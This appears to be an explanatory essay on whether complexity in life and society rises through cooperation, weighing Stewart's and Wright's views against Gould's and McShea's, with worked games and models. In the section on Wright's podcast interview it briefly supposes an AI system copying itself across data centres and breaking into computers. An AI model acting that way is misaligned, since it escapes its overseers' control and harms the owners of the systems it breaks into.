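# Does complexity grow through cooperation, and can its long-run course be foreseen?

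## What complexity, cooperation and prediction mean here

Life on Earth began with single cells or something simpler, and for most of its history it consisted of little else. It now also includes trees, animals, ant colonies and human societies, and those societies have built machines with many thousands of parts. One explanation for this growth in complexity is that units keep joining into larger cooperating ones: genes into genomes, cells into bodies, people into states. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart, who thinks that cooperation spreads when a "manager" controls a group and ensures that members benefit from helping, expects this joining to continue. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attributed the growth instead to life spreading without direction from the simplest possible starting point. Other writers accept that complexity grows but deny that anyone can predict what it will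 produce.

Does complexity grow through cooperation, and can anyone foresee its long-run course? The second question matters to people who plan for advanced AI, because their plans assume something about the distant future. Both answers depend heavily on what we mean by complexity, cooperation and prediction.

### Three measures of complexity

The best-known argument for a general rise in complexity is little more than a sequence of pictures: a single cell, an invertebrate, an early vertebrate, a mammal, a human being. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996), the biologist Daniel McShea objected that such a sequence is a single case and leaves complexity undefined. McShea proposed counting structure and ignoring function. A system is then more complex the more different types of parts or interactions it has, so a wrecked car counts as complex along with a working one. This definition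 is practical because biologists often do not know what a part is for, but can still count parts. For example, the position of the human heart on the left may or may not have a function.

The simplest measure of this sort is the number of kinds of parts at one level, such as the number of cell types in an animal. Another is the number of nested levels. An animal is one level above a free-living single-celled organism because it consists of many cells. McShea (2021), in *Evolution of Complexity*, calls these horizontal and vertical complexity. A third measure is specialisation, or how much the parts differ from one another. Two ant colonies may both have three types of worker, but in one colony the types look nearly alike, while in the other the soldiers are huge and the nurses tiny. Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate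 ‘complexity space’*, apply this idea to ant colonies and to the body segments of trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. They measure the differences between parts separately from the number of parts, so two systems can be complex in different ways without either being more complex than the other.

Different measures of complexity can give different results for the same animal, as they do for dicyemids, microscopic parasites that live in the kidneys of octopuses and their relatives. An adult has only about 30 cells and no gut, circulatory system or body cavity. Dicyemids' genes place them near the flatworms, which means that they descend from animals with more complicated bodies, although zoologists once took them for a halfway stage between single-celled life and true animals. Lu, Kanda and colleagues (2019), in *Dicyemid Mesozoans*, sequenced the genome of one species and found just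 5,012 protein-coding genes.

Complexity in this lineage therefore fell steeply when measured by kinds of parts, but it did not fall when measured by nested levels, because a dicyemid is still a body made of cells. A finer scale that counted organs as a separate level would show a loss. Some specialisation survived. Eight cells at the front grip the host's tissue, other outer cells absorb food from its urine, and embryos develop inside a central cell. The life cycle is elaborate, with sexual and asexual modes of reproduction that each include a larva and an adult.

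The measures can also disagree when complexity seems to be rising. Once a larger whole takes over feeding, defence and reproduction, the cells inside it no longer need many of their own parts. In *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, McShea (2002) hypothesised that cells tend to lose these parts, and his 2021 survey reports some evidence for such losses. A new level can therefore appear while the cells within it come to have fewer kinds of parts. McShea doubts that any useful overall score exists, and compares complexity with size: a balloon can be larger than a cannonball by volume but smaller by mass.

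### Cooperation and free riders

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call a trait cooperative if it benefits another individual and has evolved at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits. Cow dung feeds beetles, for example, but cows do not produce it because beetles gain from it. The same definition works for people and organisations if learning, custom or deliberate choice takes the place of genetic evolution.

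Cooperation can be exploited. Suppose each bacterium in a colony uses energy to make and release a substance that helps all nearby cells grow. A mutant that makes none still absorbs what its neighbours release, and it can use the energy it saves to divide. It leaves more descendants than the cells around it, so mutants make up a growing share of the colony. As they spread, less of the substance circulates, and eventually every cell may grow more slowly than if all had kept producing it. Biologists call the mutant a cheat. The more general term is free rider, which means a unit that benefits from cooperation without contributing its share.

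The free-rider problem may be older than cells. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes it in models of the first replicating molecules. In these models, a parasitic molecule copies itself faster than its helpful neighbours and gives nothing in return, which can destabilise the system. But researchers can also see free riders where there are none. *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (Okasha, 2022) endorses a complaint that some microbiologists call any substance a microbe releases a "public good", whether or not making it burdens the microbe or the substance helps the neighbours.

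West and colleagues argue that cooperation can evolve only if acting together brings a benefit, such as when a clump of cells can evade predators, and something directs that benefit back to the cooperator or its relatives. Within a species, kinship can be enough to do this. Rewards and punishments can do it even between species. Legumes supply more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and squid get rid of luminous bacteria that fail to glow.

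### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the case of kinship into a formula. Selection favours a costly act of help when

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the recipient, both of which can be counted in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a recent common ancestor.

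Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. If an act leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives the sibling three more, rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so selection favours helping. The three extra nieces or nephews carry, on average, as many copies of the helper's genes as 1.5 of the helper's own offspring would. Between first cousins, whose relatedness is 0.125, rB for the same act is only 0.375, so selection works against it.

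Among clones relatedness is 1, so the same act now brings in 3 against a cost of 1. More importantly, the rule becomes B > C, so selection favours every act that gives the recipient more than it costs the helper. Between siblings the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Selection therefore favours an act with a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1 between clones, but not between siblings (0.75 is less than 1). Within a clone, the acts that best spread an individual's genes also best serve the group, and a cell that withheld its help would only be exploiting copies of itself. This holds as long as the copies stay genetically identical. Cancer begins when mutations make one line of cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

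Relatedness seems to have mattered a great deal in the evolution of multicellular bodies. According to West and colleagues, permanent multicellular life arose only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the group a clone. Cellular slime moulds instead form bodies by gathering separate cells under harsh conditions, and they are still multicellular only part of the time.

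### The major transitions

Much of the modern debate about cooperation and complexity goes back to the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight such transitions.

| | From | To | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Fusion |
| 2 | Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Fusion |
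| 3 | RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Inheritance |
| 4 | Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Fusion |
| 5 | Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Inheritance |
| 6 | Single-celled eukaryotes | Animals, plants and fungi | Fusion |
| 7 | Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproducing castes | Fusion |
| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language | Inheritance |

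The last column separates fusions from changes of inheritance, which the original list mixes. In a fusion, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the mitochondria that supply a eukaryotic cell with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. In a change of inheritance, information passes between generations in a new way, as when DNA took over from RNA or when language let people hand on what they had learned. Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, calling the two kinds "Fusions" and "Information Leaps".

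Okasha would keep only the fusions and remove the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, would also remove the code and language, so that the remaining events form a coherent class. Szathmáry defends the double definition, so the term "major transition" still covers both fusions and new forms of inheritance. The two kinds of change often go together. For example, a body with a division of labour needs its liver cells to produce more liver cells when they divide, which requires a form of inheritance on top of the genes.

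In 2015, Szathmáry revised the list and cut it to seven. He treated the origin of chromosomes as a stage in the origin of the first cells. He removed sex because a mating pair does not become part of anything larger and does not reproduce as a pair. He added plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Plastids descend from bacteria that entered eukaryotic cells long after such cells had become established.

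Szathmáry kept language on his list and credits it with large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin. West and colleagues leave humans out because they judge that human groups meet neither of their requirements for a complete fusion, which are that the parts can no longer reproduce outside the whole and that almost no conflict remains among them. Some other animals meet one requirement. Social aphids have very little conflict but can do without their colony, while *Melipona* bees depend on theirs but still have too much conflict inside it.

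Hamilton's rule explains some fusions better than others. Biologists call a fusion fraternal when like units join, as the cells of a clone do, and their kinship restrains conflict. A fusion is egalitarian when unlike units join, as a host cell and a bacterium did. Their relatedness is effectively zero, so kinship cannot restrain conflict between them. Szathmáry points instead to fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner can multiply in ways that harm the other.

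A fusion adds a nested level by definition, as Okasha observes, so it always raises complexity in this sense. But we need evidence to explain why units fuse, and to tell whether the parts of the new whole then become more varied and specialised. A change of inheritance need not add a level. Cells that switched from RNA to DNA, for example, were still single cells.

### Driven and passive trends

In a driven trend, a force such as selection pushes most lineages in the same direction. In a passive trend, the average or the maximum rises because lineages spread without direction away from a lower limit, such as the simplest cell that can survive.

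Either process could lead from a world of bacteria to one that also contains elephants. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) proposed that the transitions might explain why some lineages had grown more complex, but they saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to do so, and no evidence that they do.

### Direction, timing and content

A forecast can be about the direction of change, its timing, or what in particular will appear. Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting the others right.

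An observer of the early Earth who predicted that organisms would come to have more nested levels would have been right about the direction of change. In *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, McShea and Changizi (2003) trace the rise in the maximum number of levels through the eukaryotic cell, the multicellular individual and the integrated colony. Timing would have been much harder to predict. Eukaryotic cells appear in the fossil record perhaps 1.6 billion years ago, but Robin and colleagues note that they remained a minor part of a bacterial world for about a billion years before large multicellular forms spread. Predicting content would have meant foreseeing particular organisms, such as octopuses and the relative of the flatworms that shrank to 30 cells and came to live in octopus kidneys.

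Forecasts about human society often treat complexity, cooperation and prediction together. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, starts from 14 milestones between the control of fire and AI. Modis assumes that all of them are equally important, and defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The sooner the next milestone follows, the more complexity a milestone is therefore taken to add. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the results, and the curve peaks at about the present.

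The forecast of direction is that later milestones will add less and less complexity. The forecast of timing comes from the same curve, which implies a gap of about 27 years after AI, dated to 2023, and so puts the next cluster of milestones around 2050. The forecast of content names bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. That list does not come from the curve, so the cluster could arrive on schedule and consist of something else. The direction and the date are also less certain than the curve's close fit suggests (an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), because Modis selected the milestones and gave them equal weight, and the spacing of inventions is at best an indirect guide to how many kinds of parts a society has, how many levels it contains or how specialised its members are.

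## The view that evolution moves towards wider cooperation

Stewart (2000), in *Evolution's Arrow*, argues that cooperation has spread over larger and larger scales and will keep spreading. His evidence is that about three billion years ago it extended over roughly a millionth of a metre, the size of an early cell, while people now work together across the whole planet, up to 12 million metres apart, and did so over 380 million metres during the moon landings. In his account, the fusions that produced cells, bodies and insect colonies continue in human societies, and each new group becomes a building block for the next.

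Stewart compares this sequence to the idea of evolution before Darwin. Many people had noticed patterns in nature that evolution would account for, but they knew of no mechanism, so others could dismiss the patterns as coincidence. Stewart set out to supply the missing mechanism for the growth of cooperation, and *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (2019) gives a compact version of his account.

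### Stewart's argument

Stewart claims that the number of nested levels of cooperative organisation rises over time, and that the largest cooperative organisations grow in scale. He does not claim that every kind of complexity rises, and he accepts that selection often makes organisms simpler. A rainforest does not count as a cooperative organisation, however many species live in it, because it does not act or evolve as a single managed unit. In *The direction of evolution* (2014), Stewart calls this trend integration and separates it from diversification, the spread of living things into new environments and sources of energy.

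The argument starts from the benefits of cooperation. Members of a group can specialise, and a large group can control more resources and act over a wider area than an individual. Effective groups should therefore outcompete isolated individuals in many situations.

Free riders make it hard for cooperation to evolve. One of Stewart's examples in *Evolution's Arrow* is an industry that needs skilled workers. A firm that pays to train its staff can lose them to a rival that trains nobody. Each firm does better by cutting back on training, so the whole industry runs short of skills. Stewart thinks the same barrier applies to molecules, cells and animals. He also thinks the trend towards wider cooperation depends on this barrier, because if cooperation evolved easily, living things would have used up its benefits long ago and the trend would have stopped.

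What removes the barrier, in Stewart's view, is management. He means any process with the power to reward members who contribute and to suppress those who free ride. Under good management, members gain when they help the group and lose when they harm it, so even selfish members have a reason to cooperate. He gives three examples:

- In the forerunners of cells, RNA molecules supported the production of useful enzymes and suppressed side reactions that contributed nothing.
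- A firm pays employees who meet their targets and dismisses those who do not.
- A state funds an army that protects everyone, and punishes people who steal or break contracts.

A group can also be managed from within. In insect colonies and early multicellular organisms, Stewart says, the manager is a set of genetic predispositions that every member carries. These can lead members to feed cooperators or punish free riders. Because there is no visible ruler, he says, observers often wrongly assume that the cooperation arose without any control.

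Management spreads because it produces extra benefits and the manager can keep some of them. Competition between groups then favours those whose managers serve them well.

Stewart expects this process to repeat indefinitely, unless it meets some physical limit, because even the largest units could still gain by cooperating with one another. The next step would be a single organisation on the scale of the planet, which would include nations, ecosystems and technology such as AI. It would later spread into space, join with similar organisations from other planets, and eventually extend to galaxies and the universe.

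### A public-goods game

A game shows why management could matter so much. Ten players each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pot. The pot then triples, and all ten players receive equal shares whether they paid or not. Each 1 paid in becomes 3 and brings every player 0.3, so the player who paid it is 0.7 worse off.

The table gives one player's net result for each choice.

| The other nine | Contribute | Free ride | Free ride and pay a fine of 0.8 |
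|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| None contributes | −0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |

Without a fine, a player gets 0.7 more by free riding, whatever the others do. If all ten players reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains anything. A fine of more than 0.7 makes paying the better choice. If the manager catches only half of the free riders, the fine has to be more than 1.4.

When everyone contributes, the players pay 10 and receive 30, a total gain of 20. Management is therefore worth having if it costs less than 20. If it costs 5, each player can pay 0.5 towards it and still gain 1.5.

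The same calculation applies to larger groups. With 1,000 players, a contributor gets back only 0.003 of each unit, so a fine that every free rider has to pay must exceed 0.997. The total gain rises to 2,000. The necessary fine never exceeds the contribution, while the gain grows in proportion to the group, which fits Stewart's claim that there is always something left to gain at the next scale. But this assumes that the pot still triples in a larger group and that management costs less than 2 per member. Growth stops when costs exceed gains, which could happen because strangers are harder to watch than neighbours and distant members may have little to offer each other.

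Stewart himself describes such a limit. Many bacteria live in the narrow gaps between soil particles. The management that holds a body together works only if its cells stay in contact, but a body of joined cells would not fit into the gaps.

The game also does not specify who receives the 20. A manager who took 19 would leave the ten players with 0.1 each, and they would still be slightly better off than with no cooperation. If they could not leave, the manager could take more. Stewart's answer is again competition between groups, in which a group with a greedy manager should tend to lose to one whose manager leaves more for its members. Stewart (2017) also looks for ways to organise a society so that its government's interests match those of everyone else.

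### Testing the theory

Stewart accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that anyone who projects a trend must identify its cause and make claims that could turn out false. He offers several predictions:

- Cooperative organisations at every level will be nested hierarchies.
- Powerful management will have organised each new level at the start.
- Threats such as nuclear war and global warming will push nations towards global governance.
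- Life on other planets will show the same stepwise joining, though the details will differ widely.

He adds that simulations could test whether management has the effects he describes.

Nested hierarchies are weak evidence for this view, because any series of fusions produces them, whatever caused the units to fuse. The prediction of powerful early management is more demanding, and animal bodies are hard to reconcile with it. In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart treats specialisation as a sacrifice that selection would normally disfavour, since a highly specialised cell cannot found a new body. But the cells in most bodies are clones of one another, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours the specialist's help even if no other cell rewards or punishes it. Stewart could reply that the shared genes are themselves a form of internal management. Management would then include almost anything that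 keeps cooperation stable, and it is hard to imagine a lasting cooperative group without it.

The theory adds more where the partners are unrelated, such as mitochondria and their host cells. Even here control is incomplete. Plants generally pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. In some species with both male and female parts, mitochondrial genes suppress the pollen and increase the number of seeds. Stewart cites this as evidence of how hard the free-rider problem is, but it also shows that partners can stay together for a very long time even if management does not remove all conflict.

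A similar difficulty affects Stewart's reply to Gould, who pointed out that bacteria have thrived for billions of years without becoming more complex. Stewart answers that some bacteria did join larger wholes, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. He says the others have lacked management that could make joining beneficial, and that people are now bringing more of them into organisations that humans manage. This may be right, but if a failure to join always means that suitable management was missing, we need an independent way to tell when management will appear. West and colleagues warn that not all cooperative groups are on their way to a major transition. Stewart's theory has no rule for telling which ones are, so it predicts the direction of evolution but not when transitions will happen.

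The prediction about nations is also hard to test. Stewart says the pressure towards global governance may fail and that civilisation might end this century, so neither a world organisation nor a collapse would refute him. It would count more clearly against him if separate nations survived these threats for centuries without common management.

### Wright and non-zero-sum games

The journalist Robert Wright reached a similar conclusion through game theory in his book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny*. KurzweilAI republished its introduction as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001). In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both can gain or both can lose. Wright's example is the crew of Apollo 13, the spacecraft that broke down on its way to the Moon in 1970. The three astronauts would either all get home or all die, so their interests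 were identical.

Wright sees one pattern throughout human history, going back at least 15,000 years. A new technology makes richer forms of mutual gain possible, and people then develop social structures to achieve those gains. In a 2003 lecture, *Technology and Interdependence*, he mentioned the Hanseatic League, a group of German trading towns that fought off pirates to protect their mutual gains from trade. He extends the pattern to biology, where natural selection produces the new "technologies" and genes, cells or animals take the place of people.

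Wright accepts that people exploit one another and that non-zero-sum games can end in shared losses, but he claims that mutual benefit outweighs exploitation over the long run, so people come to depend on larger and larger networks. Conflict contributes to this too. Fukuyama's review of the book, *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, notes that much of the cooperation Wright describes arose because groups had to compete with, and often fight, other groups. A war may be close to zero-sum between two sides, but the members of each side tend to win or lose together.

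The word "destiny" in the subtitle of *Nonzero* means something less than certainty. Wright compares humanity to a poppy seed, which is "destined" to become a poppy even though a bird may eat it or a baker may put it on a bagel. He considers organisation on a planetary scale extremely likely, but the book's introduction also says that "we could blow up the world". He does not claim to know the details, such as whether a future world order would allow more or less freedom and privacy. He is confident about the direction of change but leaves much of its content open.

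Wright's pattern needs something like Stewart's management to work. The ten players in the public-goods game are in a non-zero-sum situation, with a possible gain of 20, but without a fine they still end up with nothing. A technology can create the opportunity to gain from cooperation, but some institution or norm has to make cooperation the better choice for each person.

Fukuyama, who also believes that history has a direction, objects that game theory rarely predicts a single outcome. Suppose the ten players have to punish free riders themselves. If everyone contributes and is ready to punish, nobody gains by stopping their contributions. If nobody contributes or punishes, a player who starts doing so alone only loses. Both situations are stable, and a group can stay in the worse one for a long time. Fukuyama mentions economists who think that China spent most of a millennium in such a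 trap.

Fukuyama adds that a dictatorship and a democracy can both provide public goods, although the difference matters enormously to the people who live under them. Planetary governance might arrive only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and might then be a giant police state. His objection is therefore compatible with a trend towards wider cooperation over thousands of years, but it leaves the theory with little use for predicting the next few decades or the kind of world order to expect.

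Beliefnet's *Good Guys Finish First* (2000), another review, advises readers to be sceptical of claims that history always moves in a desirable direction. Stewart makes no such claim. In *Evolution's Arrow* he argues that nation states proved their evolutionary superiority by replacing tribal societies over most of the planet, but that people in tribal societies arguably had happier and more meaningful lives.

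### *The God Test*

In June 2026, Wright applied the argument to AI in *The God Test* (Wright, 2026), which presents AI as a threshold in the history of life on the planet, not only in the history of technology. Part of his reason is how engineers make it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins training with no information about what words mean. It develops a way of representing their meanings by trial and error at predicting text. Wright regards this as a kind of natural selection that does in months what took hundreds of thousands or millions of years in human brain evolution. The comparison is loose, because training mostly adjusts one network repeatedly rather than selecting among rivals that reproduce.

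The link to cooperation comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest and palaeontologist who coined the word "noosphere" in the 1920s for a network of human minds that communication technology was drawing together across the planet. Wright expects this network to become more like a global brain, with people and AI systems as its "neurons". He argues that AI makes such a brain more necessary, because he sees no other realistic way to protect human interests, but also more dangerous to build.

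In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss why the dangers of AI call for cooperation between nations. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system could copy itself from one data centre to another and break into computers as it spread. No nation can protect itself from such dangers through its own policies alone. In Wright's terms, relations between nations have become more non-zero-sum, because nations now share larger possible losses. He expects AI to transform human life more abruptly than anything before it, but thinks the alternative paths ahead are "discernible".

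The reviewer for The New Republic calls it "nonsense" to say that evolution has a direction or necessarily selects for complexity. Bacteria, worms and algae still exist, many fairly simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. These facts are evidence against a force that pushes every lineage towards complexity. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the largest cooperative organisations keep growing, since that could happen in a single lineage while the rest stayed as they were. But a trend in a single lineage might also have arisen without a driving force.

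The same reviewer doubts that a common threat will unite humanity, arguing that the threat of nuclear war has existed for over 80 years and has made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. Scialabba (2026) finds Wright's case for international governance obvious, but similarly argues that the cases for nuclear disarmament and for strict limits on greenhouse gases have been just as obvious for decades, and governments have not acted on them. The reviewer's claim that people have become no more cooperative goes too far, since states did agree to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Wright's 2003 lecture cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. But Wright himself writes in the NonZero Newsletter that few such treaties are global, and that they often lack means of enforcement and tend to fray.

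Other reviewers were more sympathetic to Wright's warning than to his remedy, which includes overcoming tribal habits of thought. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) calls his solutions overly simplistic. A *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog finds the advice underwhelming next to the cosmic claims, but sees some hope because external threats often dissolve tribal fights. In *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI that goes far beyond jobs*, Wright told Lichtenberg (2026) that catastrophes lead to ambitious thinking about new world orders, and that he hoped it would not take one this time.

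### An organisation without rivals

Stewart's theory relies heavily on competition between groups, which spreads good management and limits how much a manager can take. A planetary organisation would have no competitors on Earth because, as Stewart writes, "there can only be one global organization at a time." He concludes that the process behind all the earlier steps cannot produce this one, and that people will have to build it deliberately.

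This concession may be slightly too broad. Rivalry between nations could still lead to a single organisation if one bloc conquered or absorbed the others, as Rome did around the Mediterranean. But such a contest would reward the ability to defeat rivals, and once it was over, the winner would face no competitor that treated its members better. Wright has the same worry, noting in the *Scaling Laws* interview that if the planet became a totalitarian state, it would have no rivals. He therefore wants global governance to be as decentralised as possible.

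Shared threats might take the place of competition, and Stewart expects them to push nations together. But a threat to everyone puts nations in the position of the ten players before anyone has appointed a manager. If the danger is so great that the pot grows sixfold instead of threefold, the total gain from full cooperation rises from 20 to 50, yet a contributor still gets back only 0.6 of each 1 they put in. With ten players, a player gains by contributing only if the pot grows more than tenfold.

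Cooperation is easier in small groups. If two players pay into a pot that triples, each gets back 1.5 for every 1 they paid, so no fine is needed. This gives some support to Wright's remark that the United States and China could do a lot about AI between themselves, but it does not show that nearly 200 nations will form a lasting organisation.

Another candidate is foresight, in which Stewart places his hopes. Unlike bacteria, people can imagine the results of a bad plan and drop it before it kills them. They could also study how cells and bodies came to cooperate and apply the lessons to nations. But a forecast that relies on foresight depends on what people will decide. Stewart's theory describes what a stable global organisation would require, but it gives no reason to think that governments will agree to create one. He says himself that the process will continue only if humanity chooses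 to continue it.

Stewart also appeals to selection among planets. He argues that those that fail to organise themselves will tend to die out, while those that succeed will survive and eventually join together. Even if this is true, it gives no reason to think Earth will be among the survivors. It is also very hard to check. Stewart expects advanced civilisations to avoid contact with planets like ours, so the lack of observations does not count against him.

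Wright's poppy seed analogy has a related weakness. We know what a poppy seed can become because people have watched many of them grow, but nobody has watched another planet go through this process, and our own planet's history is unfinished. The closest record we have is of earlier fusions on Earth, but these happened among many competing groups, most of which could fail without ending the process.

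The trend therefore supports only a conditional forecast at the planetary scale. If a global organisation forms and lasts, it will probably have some way to make contributing more rewarding than free riding, since nations face the same temptation as the ten players. Whether and when one forms depends on choices that neither Stewart nor Wright claims to be able to predict.

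## The view that complexity rises without cooperation driving it

Stewart limits his claim to cooperative organisation partly because he accepts Gould's argument in *Full House* (1996) against any general drive towards complexity. The earliest living things were about as simple as life can be, so their descendants had little room to become simpler and a lot of room to become more complex. If they changed in every direction, average and maximum complexity would both rise. Stewart agrees that this would happen even if selection never favoured complexity.

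Other researchers have proposed that the parts of organisms become different when nothing keeps them alike, that parts can come to depend on one another by accident, or that selection makes many kinds of systems more functional over time. None of these explanations for rising complexity requires cooperation as the cause.

### Gould's passive trend

Gould called the lower limit on complexity a wall and compared evolution to a drunkard staggering beside it. The drunkard has no preferred direction but cannot walk through the wall, so he tends to end up farther from it over time.

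A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Each lineage starts at 0, the wall, and at every step moves one unit up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 can only move up. After n steps, the lineages' average distance from the wall is roughly √(2n/π).

| | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the wall | 8 | 80 |
| Farthest of 1,000 lineages (typical) | 34 | 340 |
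| Share of lineages within 10 units of the wall | 73% | 9% |

Both the average and the maximum rise, although nothing pushes the lineages upwards. The rise slows down, since the average gets only ten times as far in a hundred times as many steps. Many lineages stay near the wall, and even after 10,000 steps, the ten units next to it hold more lineages than any other ten units in a row.

Life on Earth has stayed closer to the wall than the lineages in this model. Emerson, in *A newfound respect for the microbial world*, quotes a 1997 interview in which Gould said that for 3.5 billion years this had been "really, a bacterial planet". Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, finds the same pattern at smaller scales. Arthropods are far more numerous and diverse than vertebrates and their relatives, and macaques are thriving while many great apes are close to extinction. If selection generally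 favoured complexity, we would expect simpler forms to be becoming less common in most groups.

Miconi also points out that Gould accepted that "the most complex creature has tended to increase in elaboration through time", though several writers have portrayed him as denying any increase in complexity. Gould did reject the idea that a general bias towards complexity caused the increase.

Natural selection can direct every lineage in a passive trend, as Miconi explains, provided it pushes different lineages in different directions. Another misreading treats a passive trend as one without selection. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, for example, summarises Gould's view as organisms that merely "wander" into complexity. Selection has produced complex eyes many times, yet some cave fish have lost theirs. Dust mites have lost their stomach and have to eat the same food several times.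 Some contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils descend from mammals but have lost a whole level of organisation, since their cells now live as single-celled parasites.

However, a wall of minimum complexity is not enough to produce a passive trend. Miconi noted in 2008 that computer programs that imitate evolution had produced nothing like the growth of complexity in nature. For complexity to keep rising, a small change at each stage must be able to produce a more complex design that survives long enough to become the starting point for the next. Gould's argument explains why average complexity rises if lineages are free to become more or less complex, but it doesn't explain why they are able to do so.

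### Testing for a driving force

McShea describes two ways to tell a driven trend from a passive one, and biologists also use a third:

- **The minimum.** If even the simplest members of a growing group become more complex, something is probably pushing the whole group upwards. If the minimum stays where it was, the trend could be of either kind.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Away from the wall, a passive trend should include about as many decreases as increases. A driven trend should include more increases.
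- **Skew within subgroups.** A wall gives the whole group a long tail on the complex side. A subgroup far from the wall should have no such tail unless something is driving it too.

Checking the minimum can easily miss a weak drive. Suppose 51 out of every 100 steps in the model go up. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage would be more than 200 units from the wall, compared with 80 without a drive, but about 2 in every 1,000 lineages would still be within ten units of it. After 100 steps, the average would be about 9 instead of 8, a difference that any test might miss.

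McShea's 1996 survey reported mixed results.

| Group | Measure | Result | Kind of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals as a whole | Number of cell types | Minimum did not change | Either |
| Free-living aquatic arthropods | Types of leg pair | Minimum rose for a time | Probably driven |
| Vertebrates | Differences between vertebrae | Minimum roughly stable, no excess of increases | Probably passive |
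| Ammonoids (extinct relatives of squid) | Curves within curves in the seams of the shell | Minimum rose slightly, but the spread of values suggested no drive | Disputed |

McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism" about whether animals in general had become more complex. Biologists had examined few groups, and in most of them a trend was visible before anyone measured it. Nobody had checked whether changes in legs or vertebrae reflect changes in the whole animal. Even the counts of cell types were doubtful, because biologists had studied vertebrates more closely than other animals and so had probably distinguished more types in them.

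Two later studies used larger samples. In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) looked at how crustaceans divide their limbs among different functions. They found a "probably driven" trend toward greater complexity in many independent lineages.

Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) compared the backbones of 1,136 living species in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*. A backbone scores higher on their complexity indices if its vertebrae are divided more evenly among regions. The southern long-nosed armadillo, with 7 vertebrae in the neck, 9 in the chest and 5 in the lower back, therefore scores higher than Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, which has 6, 23 and 3.

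Increases in backbone complexity outnumbered decreases across the mammal family tree and were larger on average, as expected in a driven trend. But only about a quarter to a third of the skew came from within the major groups, so Li and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to passive processes, with a smaller driven component. They had to estimate the backbones of ancestors from living species, and these estimates are especially unreliable when there is a trend.

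This result and McShea's finding that increases did not outnumber decreases in vertebrates could both be right, because McShea measured how much vertebrae differ in size and shape, while Li and colleagues counted how many belong to each region. Passive spreading seems to explain much of the rise in these kinds of complexity, but probably not all of it. Where a drive exists, it need not involve cooperation. Selection could favour a crustacean with more specialised legs simply because it swims or feeds better.

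### The zero-force law

Gould's argument depends on a wall, but McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, propose that complexity tends to rise even far from one. They compare an organism to a new picket fence. Pollen stains one picket, an animal chips the paint off another, and mould rots the bottom of a third. The pickets grow less alike as different accidents happen to them, even though nothing is acting to make the fence more varied. McShea expects the segments of a worm, or the cells of a body, to grow less alike too as they accumulate mutations.

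According to the law, complexity and diversity tend to increase in any system with variation and heredity. Selection, other forces and constraints can strengthen or overcome this tendency. "Complexity" here means only the number of types of parts or the degree of difference between them, so useless and even harmful differences count.

Suppose two pickets start at the same height, and each randomly gains or loses a millimetre every year. The square of their difference grows by an average of 2 square millimetres a year, so the typical difference is about 14 mm after 100 years (the square root of 200) and about 141 mm after 10,000. The average square grows at the same rate however different the pickets already are, so its growth doesn't depend on their starting out alike.

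McShea and Brandon compare their law to inertia in physics. A moving object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, and they argue that parts likewise keep diverging unless something stops them. Selection often stops them, because an animal may need matching legs or wings. On this view, biologists should ask why organisms are not more complex. In a later book, McShea and Brandon describe selection and the zero-force law as the two important factors that govern complexity.

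The law concerns the variation that selection can work on. It does not directly explain how a working organ such as an eye arises, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biology's First Law* points out.

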